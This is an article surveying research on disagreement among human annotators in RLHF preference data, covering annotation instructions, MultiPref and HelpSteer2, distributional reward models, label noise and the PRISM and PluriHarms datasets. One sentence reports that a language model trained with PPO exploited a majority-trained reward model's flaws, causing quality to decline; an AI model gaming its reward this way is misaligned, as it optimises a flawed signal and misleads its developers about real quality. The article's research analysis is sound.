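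The bank has good reasons for its instructions. It will be held responsible for what the assistant says, and it may know that customers who have just lost money react badly to jokes. Vague instructions wouldn't necessarily reveal what annotators want, either. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, points out that someone told only to make sure responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Annotators will choose differently, so their labels will measure different things. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement rates in RLHF research. Leaving "quality" undefined in the Birmingham study may have had the same effect.

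It's also possible that annotators often have no settled preference that instructions could replace. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on decades of behavioral research to argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the context. On this view, even the simple question "Which do you prefer?" influences the answer.

The case against detailed instructions is that they hide disagreement developers may need to know about. If a rule determines the answer, high agreement shows that annotators followed the rule, not that the rule was good. Annotators may also stop reporting problems that the rule's author didn't foresee. A company that tells annotators what to prefer can still advertise its model as trained on human preferences. Coyne warns that this makes responsibility for the model's behavior appear to rest partly with annotators or the public, even though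 the company has kept most of the control.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views by arguing that training and wording can change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. This is plausible in their game, where the researchers taught everyone the goal and could check whether an algorithm recovered it from the labels. With text, there is no known goal to check the labels against. If new instructions change 20% of the labels, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators are now expressing their own views more accurately or have adopted the developer's.

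The right instructions therefore depend on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes labels that extend the developer's own judgment, labels that are evidence about something, and labels that give annotators real authority over the model. The table applies these distinctions to four tasks.

| Purpose of the labels | A suitable question | What high agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's policy on tone | Which response best fits company policy? | Annotators understand the policy |
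| Check a medication dose | Given what you know, is this correct? | Annotators may know the answer, or share a mistake |
| Learn what a community finds offensive | Would most people find this offensive? | The community has a common view, or the sample is too narrow |
| Let the public settle a political controversy | Should the model be able to say this? | The public agrees, or the sample is too narrow |

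When labels are meant to reflect the developer's policy, it is appropriate to give annotators detailed instructions and test them against the researchers' own labels. Annotators who check facts need expertise, and instructions can tell them which errors matter. In both cases, low agreement suggests that something has gone wrong.

Disagreement between labelers isn't a warning sign when the aim is to learn what a community thinks or to let the public decide. For these aims, a developer needs a representative sample and shouldn't remove people for disagreeing with the researchers or with each other. The instructions should explain the task without suggesting an answer. Checking whether a second sample from the same population produces a similar split is a better test of these labels than measuring agreement between labelers.

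Coyne's framework is more useful for finding contradictions in a project than for deciding every case. One of the paper's examples is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne would give this decision to the public, while accepting that the result is a fact. Someone who thinks a model should always state well-established facts would give it to experts or the developer, and the framework doesn't settle who is right. Giving annotators authority also requires the developer to accept decisions it dislikes, which few companies have offered to do.

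Most preference labels mix several of these purposes, because annotators judge facts, tone and offensiveness with a single click. Coyne recommends using different annotators and instructions for each quality. Yasunaga and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they had experts judge the correctness of each response before comparing the two. They defined major errors narrowly in their instructions, but let annotators decide how to weigh qualities such as depth and creativity.

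Separate labels cost more, and someone still has to combine them. If experts say that response A is more accurate and the public finds response B less offensive, a developer must decide how much each judgment counts before training a model. Coyne acknowledges this problem and notes that a single overall label has it too. With a single label, each annotator sets the weights privately unless the instructions set them for everyone.

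## Why annotators disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and what reward models learn from it

Each annotator decides how much accuracy, tone and length matter, so some will pick opposite responses. For years outsiders could not study these disagreements, because public preference datasets either had one annotator per pair or gave only a combined result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and examined the pairs on which annotators disagreed in *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

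MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has about 10,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, four annotators chose a response or a tie and said whether their preference was slight or significant. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators read both responses in each pair and scored the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by subtracting one score from the other, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

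A pair has diverging preferences if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Choose a response or a tie | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
| Annotators | 189 people from Prolific | About 1,000 US crowdworkers from Scale AI |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
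| Kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

The share of disputed pairs rises with the number of people who label each one, so the 39% does not mean that 39% of annotators dissented. If every annotator independently picks the less popular response 10% of the time, two annotators will conflict on 18% of pairs and four will conflict on 34%. The kappas weight each disagreement by the square of its distance, so they aren't comparable with unweighted ones. On MultiPref's five-step scale, a disagreement between opposite ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step.

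Several differences between the projects could explain why HelpSteer2 has fewer disputes. HelpSteer2's preferences come from ratings of each response, so an annotator who gives both responses a 4 has no preference and can't conflict with anyone. HelpSteer2's annotators also all lived in the United States. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model.

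### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs from both datasets and sorted the likely reasons into ten categories.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response describes the database and the other shows its command line | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift | 38% | 44% |
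| Format | Numbered points or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" | 4% | 4% |
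| Complying or refusing | Designing a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the claim that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | Two unsuitable algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. A refusal, for example, can appear once under its reason and again under the kind of choice it presented.

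Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Researchers have long known that annotators on average prefer longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A developer who corrects for the average preference will still give many people answers that are too long or too short.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. The examples make this believable, since annotators can prefer longer or shorter answers to a question about necklaces without being wrong.

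These percentages are less reliable than they look, though. The team developed the categories on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset, and three of its members then tested them by labelling 50 more from each. Their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58, which is respectable for such a loosely defined task, but samples of this size leave margins of error of about ten points. The researchers also inferred the causes by reading the responses. Almost any two responses differ in length, so they could easily have blamed length for a disagreement that had another cause.

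The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, such as false statements that some annotators missed or cared about less than others did. It doesn't cover annotators who clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention, since nobody can detect that by reading two responses. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite the study as showing that fewer than a quarter of the disputes are pure annotation errors, but the study didn't measure this, and carelessness could have contributed to disputes in any of the ten categories.

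### What a split vote should teach a reward model

A reward model trained on all annotators' votes should reproduce how those votes split. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B and nobody makes a mistake, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Many developers train reward models on the majority vote of the annotators. Pairs that annotators disagreed on then look unanimous, so the labels don't limit how large the gap between the two responses' scores can grow.

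In practice, the reward model is trained on many similar pairs, and a small panel's majority won't always favor the same side. If three annotators vote on each pair and 60% of the population prefers A, the majority will choose A 65% of the time, and the best reward gap is 0.61. With five annotators it is 0.77. With 101 it is nearly 4, which corresponds to a 98% preference for A. Hiring more annotators but keeping only the majority vote therefore makes the reward model more overconfident about taste, even though the extra votes describe people's preferences more accurately.

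Training on every individual label avoids this in theory, but if the penalty for departing from the original model is weak (a low β), the language model can still give the majority's answer almost every time.

### Confident predictions about disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and others on every individual label. The table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to the response it favored.

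| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators chose a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging preferences | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels was as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every label lowered confidence by about the same amount on both kinds of pair, so the model had apparently learned that people often disagree, but not on which pairs. On HelpSteer2, confidence was only three or four points lower on disputed pairs than on agreed ones.

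The probability hardly depends on whether annotators disagree, which is a more serious failure than its being as high as 66%. A probability of 66% isn't extreme in itself, since the observed share is 75% when three out of four annotators prefer a response.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in a popular open reward model. For 150 pairs of responses, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several.

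Their remedy changes the loss. They had Llama-3-70B label each training pair ten times and calculated a margin $m$, which is 1 if all ten labels match and 0 if they split evenly. They then trained the reward model with

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The margin pushes the scores further apart on pairs where the ten labels agree. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, a small gain on 106 pairs. Ten samples from one language model are also a poor substitute for ten people, because language models tend to understate how much people disagree.

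### Giving each score a spread

An ordinary reward model uses the gap between two scores to represent two different things. A gap of zero can mean that everyone finds the responses equally good, or that half the population strongly prefers each one. Distributional reward models separate these cases by predicting a range of scores for each response instead of one number. The main version that Zhang and colleagues built works as follows:

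1. The reward model predicts a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The standard deviation represents how much annotators would differ about it.
2. Subtracting one response's scores from the other's gives a bell curve with mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance $s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho s_A s_B$. The correlation $\rho$ allows for the fact that people who like one response tend to like a similar one. During training, the researchers base it on the share of annotators who chose a tie.
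3. Fixed cut points divide the curve into answers. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and more than 1.5 is a significant one. The area of each part is the predicted share of annotators who give that answer.
4. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares come close to the real ones.

Here is what the method predicts for two pairs whose responses have equal means:

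| Standard deviation of the difference | Significantly prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Tie | Slightly prefer B | Significantly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a gap of zero.

Another version, built for HelpSteer2, predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It classifies a response as divisive if it predicts many 1s and many 5s.

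Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the models detect disputes. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random seriously disputed pair as more likely to be disputed than a random undisputed pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' rewards as the sign of a dispute. The ordinary reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance.

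The bell-curve version reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, and the version that predicts scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Each is about 0.16 higher than the best ordinary model trained on the same dataset. On HelpSteer2, the bell-curve version improved AUROC by only 0.09. The bell-curve version predicted people's choices as accurately as ordinary models, while the 1-to-5 version was about two percentage points less accurate.

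These gains look smaller on closer inspection. Nvidia's existing Nemotron reward model scored 0.400 on MultiPref, well below chance, which means its predictions were informative in reverse. Treating a large gap between its scores for two responses as a sign of disagreement would have raised its result to 0.600, almost as high as the new method's. Perhaps people feel strongly about responses only when they differ noticeably.

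An AUROC of 0.615 is also too low for reliable filtering. Suppose 15% of pairs are seriously disputed and a developer flags the 10% that the detector scores as most likely to be disputed. If the scores are normally distributed among both disputed and undisputed pairs, only about one in four flagged pairs will be seriously disputed.

AI feedback has the same weakness as ordinary reward models. A language model used as a judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and 73% of its agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57% of disputed pairs and 65% of agreed ones. Some of the disputed pairs from the harmlessness prompts had one response that complied and one that refused. The judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of these pairs and the refusal in 18%. In a separate test on ambiguous prompts, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that answered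 several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification.

Zhang and colleagues used their HelpSteer2 detector to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts it rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant response in all 21. A developer may have good reasons to make a model refuse or ask questions when users would disagree, but a benchmark with such a judge will penalize that policy. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, which makes sense for a test that needs a clear winner.

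### Separating quality from disagreement with anchors

The fixed cut points in the bell-curve method matter because plain choices don't determine how large the standard deviations are. If annotators can only pick A or B, and their scores for the two responses are independent, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

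where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a point. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem with two extra labels for each response, called anchors. They record whether the response clears a low bar and a high bar for quality. The chances of clearing the two bars determine the mean and standard deviation of the response's quality. For example, if the bars are at −1 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If its chance of clearing the low bar were 98% instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 1.

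This ambiguity is less harmful than it sounds, because a developer could still see which responses are the most divisive if all the standard deviations doubled. Fang and colleagues also found a more practical problem. Without anchors, the standard deviations their reward model learned were strongly correlated with its mean scores, so they added little information. Anchors weakened the correlation.

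A reward model trained on MultiPref with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. The anchors came from language models or an existing reward model, and the ordinary models did not use them. The higher accuracy on RewardBench may therefore come more from outside information about quality than from better handling of disagreement.

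Among the study's ordinary models, a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels did better on RewardBench than one trained on the vote shares (75.9% against 71.7%), but worse on PPE-P (57.1% against 59.3%). Its predicted probabilities on PPE-P were also poor. Their Brier score, or average squared error, was 0.295, compared with 0.236 for the model trained on vote shares and 0.25 for always predicting 50%. In reinforcement learning with PPO, using the majority-trained reward model led to a quick decline in quality, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the language model exploiting the reward model's flaws.

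They also tried penalizing responses with a large standard deviation when picking the best of several, which selected better responses according to a stronger reward model. The penalty favors answers that few people would dislike. People with minority tastes may find these answers tolerable, but the method doesn't give them the ones they would most like.

### More than one acceptable answer

A forced choice between two good answers can make them seem to conflict. For example, people may accept either 1957 or 1963 as the year Malaysia became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, without having to pick a winner. Three people judged three responses to each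 of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

Chua and colleagues rightly argue that keeping only the winner hides these other acceptable answers. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if those acceptances had been random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The figure shows that participants accepted responses fairly readily, but by itself it is little evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of those.

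A reward model scores every response, and two good ones can both score highly. Information is lost earlier, when annotators must choose between two acceptable responses and the label they produce is the same as if one had been terrible.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect trained models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. Most responses had two or more raters, and the raters' scores differed for 85% of the responses. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in different ways, used DPO to train seven small open models on each version, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results from 0 to 1.

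| How the researchers prepared the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses it. The amount of data complicates this conclusion. Raters gave 5,475 toxicity ratings but fully agreed on only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, and training on so few examples would probably have worked badly whatever they contained.

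The comparison between average and majority ratings is more convincing because both methods use one rating per response. Averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, while the majority vote did much worse. If one of three people finds a response very toxic, the average reflects that rating but the majority vote discards it. The choice of method also affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Keeping every rating instead of the majority lowered toxicity by 0.084, while models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's.

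The results for scales need more caution because everyone answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers later merged the answers into three or two categories, dropping neutral ratings from the two-category version. People asked a yes-or-no question might answer differently. Lower toxicity is also only one goal, and it doesn't show that a model serves people with different views more fairly.

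### What random errors do to training

Most studies of noisy labels assume that each pair of responses has a correct answer, and they treat disagreement as error. They flip some of the labels to measure how much damage the errors do.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the most systematic of these experiments. The researchers treated a large reward model's preferences on Reddit summaries and chatbot replies as correct. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels and used DPO to train a small language model on them. They then measured how often the same reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of the starting model.

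When noise was below 30%, adding ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but it made the model worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Flipping a share $n$ of the labels on a clear-cut pair turns a unanimous vote into a split one. When two responses are close in quality, a team needs roughly $1/(1-2n)^2$ times as many labels to get the same evidence, and this factor grows faster as $n$ rises toward one half.

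| Labels flipped | Vote on a clear-cut pair | Best score gap | Labels needed, relative to none flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 80 to 20 | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 25 times |
| 45% | 55 to 45 | 0.20 | 100 times |

Other experiments flip labels in real human data. In *ROPO* (2024), altering 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by up to 14.4%, compared with 2.4% for a method designed to resist noise. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% reduced accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%. These flips add to whatever errors the data already contained. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. Results from flipping 20% of real labels are therefore not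 comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, who added 20% noise to clean labels.

Flipping labels at random remains a common test, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) does this at rates of 20% and 40%. People don't disagree at random, but when Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with noise that fell mainly on close pairs, the harm was similar at the same overall rate. A consistent bias is more harmful. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to length to favor shorter responses. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a method that explicitly allows for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. Annotators who share a preference for brevity could produce the same pattern without making any mistakes.

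Randomly flipping preference labels can imitate some effects of human disagreement, as AlpacaFarm's noisy simulator did with overoptimization, but it is little help in deciding what to do with a disputed pair.

### When to filter disputed pairs

Suppose everyone would prefer response A on careful reflection, but each annotator independently errs 20% of the time. Three annotators label every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. They are all right on 51.2% of pairs and all wrong on 0.8%. The developer therefore loses 48% of the pairs but cuts the error rate in the remaining labels from 20% to 1.5%, which is a good trade if labels are cheap.

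The filter has the same effect on the numbers if nobody makes a mistake and 20% of people really do prefer response B. B's share of the labels still falls from 20% to 1.5%, and the best score gap still rises from 1.4 to 4.2. The data look cleaner, but in this case the developer has removed most of the evidence that a fifth of people prefer B.

Experiments with artificial noise can show the benefit of filtering out minority labels but not the harm, because they define every minority label as an error. Gao and colleagues found that filtering by confidence helped with certain types of noise, while stronger penalties on how much the model changes in training generally didn't help. They also list noise rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench. Those rates count every disagreement with a reference judgment as noise, so they may include some differences in taste.

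Results from human data are a reason to be wary of filtering out disputed or uncertain labels. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, keeping only unanimous ratings worked worst, though the small amount of data may explain that. OpenAI's 2020 summarization project also got better results when it kept labels that annotators were unsure about.

The ten causes suggest handling disagreements more selectively. If annotators disagree about an algorithm that doesn't work, an expert can check the answer and correct the label. If they disagree about refusing a request, the developer may need to set a policy. No check will settle whether 53 words about necklaces are enough, so deleting or "correcting" those labels would hide that users want different things. Developers therefore need to know why annotators disagreed, which usually requires someone to read the pair or ask the annotators.

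### What the release of individual labels made possible

HelpSteer2 originally contained about 10,000 pairs with average scores. Nvidia had left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, and averaging the scores made the remaining disagreements hard to detect.

Average scores hide how much annotators disagree, even when the responses are paired. Suppose five people score one response 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and all of them give another response a 3. The averages are 3.4 and 3.0, which looks like a mild preference for the first response, but three people strongly preferred it and two strongly preferred the other.

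With help from the datasets' creators, Zhang and colleagues released the existing individual labels, including those on the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, and collected no new ones. They needed the individual labels to compare them with majority labels and to train a reward model to predict the spread of opinion. Fang and colleagues later used both datasets to train on vote shares. Reusing the labels was much cheaper than running a new study, since the original projects had already paid the annotators.

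Xu and colleagues want other projects to release labels in this form. They think the variety of human judgments is worth preserving for its own sake, not just because it improves reward models. They compare this to a court, which publishes its judges' dissents along with its one binding ruling. A developer can likewise train a model to follow a single policy and still record who disagreed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving this variety costs more, and that separating real differences from errors is still difficult.

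Individual labels also make it easier to check whether two teams' results match, because anyone can pool the votes across similar pairs and compare percentages instead of winners.

Neither dataset includes a second answer from the same person to the same pair, so it is unclear whether an annotator who voted against the other three had a firm preference or might have chosen differently the following week.

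## When the same person answers differently: PRISM and PluriHarms

An annotator who votes against three others may disagree with them, or may have no view and vote the other way next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (whose pages also carry the title *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*) that many labels record no settled preference. Most research on disagreement examines how to combine people's preferences or represent them fairly. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check first that the preferences exist, because combining answers cannot recover views that annotators never held.

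### Four kinds of answer

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Expected sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it | Different answers to the same item on different occasions | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers that change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
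| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or the scale, or understands a criterion differently from other people | Illogical scores, or systematic differences between groups | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude | The same answer over time and across wordings | Train on it |

The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. He reported in 1964 that many people's answers to policy questions hardly correlated with their answers to the same questions at another time. Such people have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results a lot.

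Psychologists found that people could also reverse a choice when the question changed. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. In other experiments, people chose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. In 1995 Slovic argued that people often don't already have a complete set of preferences and form them when asked.

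The political scientist John Zaller offered a third account in 1992, in which people hold many conflicting considerations and each answer depends on which ones come to mind. If Converse's explanation is right for a given label, the label contains no information about what the annotator values. If Zaller's is right, an annotator who thinks of reasons to prefer response A seven times out of ten has a real leaning toward A, and a reward model trained on many such answers would correctly score A about 0.85 points higher.

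Measurement artifacts include differences in how people interpret a word. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them the same question again won't reveal the difference.

### Different scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had scored nearly the same thing twice. For one of these, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models about subjects of their choice. For each opening message, participants saw responses from up to four models and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it.

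In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States scored how harmful it would be for an AI system to help with each of 150 requests. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by one about child trafficking. These scores are not preference labels, because nobody compared two responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items with a program that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They called an annotator's scores for a similar pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

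| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

They conclude that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent, and that the problem isn't limited to a few careless people. The figures don't support this very well. The cutoff of 15 points is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within annotators. On a bell curve centered on zero, about 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation away, so ordinary variation would produce a rate near a third.

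The PluriHarms figure also counts sensible answers as inconsistent. It is based on only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs, one request is more harmful than the other. In one of the four, the first request asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps on pupils. People scored the second request 23 points higher on average, which is reasonable. Across the four pairs, annotators scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher 106 times. These 106 answers make up 44% of the 240 inconsistencies in the table, although the paper's later analysis classifies them as consistent.

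The PRISM median of 56.4% doesn't match an earlier version of the table, in which 103 annotators, or 26.6% of those with similar pairs, had at least one inconsistent pair. Nearly three-quarters had none, so the median rate for this group would be zero. The 56.4% probably comes from a much larger set in an appendix, which has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%.

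The paper doesn't explain why the two sets differ so much. But PRISM participants scored about 30,000 responses to 8,011 opening messages, which gives roughly 42,000 to 44,000 pairs in which different models responded to the same message. If the larger set consists mostly of these pairs, its high rate shows only that people scored different responses differently, as they were asked to do.

For PluriHarms, an annotator has at most seven pairs in the main analysis, so a single pair changes that person's rate by about 14 percentage points. (The median of 36.7% equals 11 out of 30, so it may come from a looser set in the appendix with 30 pairs per person.)

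The best evidence comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. The share differing by more than 30 points was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

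Even these pairs, which one researcher judged equivalent, may not be. Annotators scored the first reactor request 15 points higher on average than the second. The first was about overriding controls while ignoring alarms, whereas the second was about maximizing power output, which some people may have read as an engineering question. No one in PluriHarms saw exactly the same request twice, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference between a person's scores came from the wording and how much would have appeared anyway.

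Ghafouri and colleagues' own survey adds little. It had 15 participants and two pairs of reworded requests, and the difference in scores was statistically significant for one pair. The results are also hard to reconcile. The average score for one pair apparently changed by about 26 points, but only about 13% of participants changed their scores by 15 points or more on either pair.

### Forty-four cases from PRISM

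For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases in which a PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They found 44 such cases, with an average difference of 35 points, then read and classified them.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
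| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | The model repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | The model agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. Someone who gave the greeting 80 both times, for example, isn't in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

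They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they treat this as evidence for their categories. But the result was almost guaranteed, because they identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

The participant who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might also have had a settled opinion of it but been unsure where to place it on the scale. An adequate greeting could be rated "perfect" because it has no faults, or near the middle because it is ordinary. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

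It's also unclear how many of the 44 cases come from separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model, and sometimes the model wrote the same thing twice. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, including a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, scored 100 and 50. Those scores were probably for two copies of the reply in a single turn, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind over time. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring on a slider adds some noise to each person's answers. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the participant never moved the slider.

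### Are consistent annotators harsher?

Random inconsistency would be a fairly mild problem, because it averages out over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans in one direction. To measure it, they had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the classifications on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five requests, they then calculated

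$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the annotator's scores}}$$

Annotators with below-median ratios scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The paper takes this to mean that unstable judgments are also more permissive.

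The ratio, though, measures how much a person's scores vary across different requests on one theme, not whether they give the same answer twice. Those requests can range from harmless to dangerous, so someone with a clear view can still have a high variance if they give 5 to a question about how background checks on gun buyers work and 95 to a request for help evading them. A person who gave every question about guns a 90 would have a ratio of zero.

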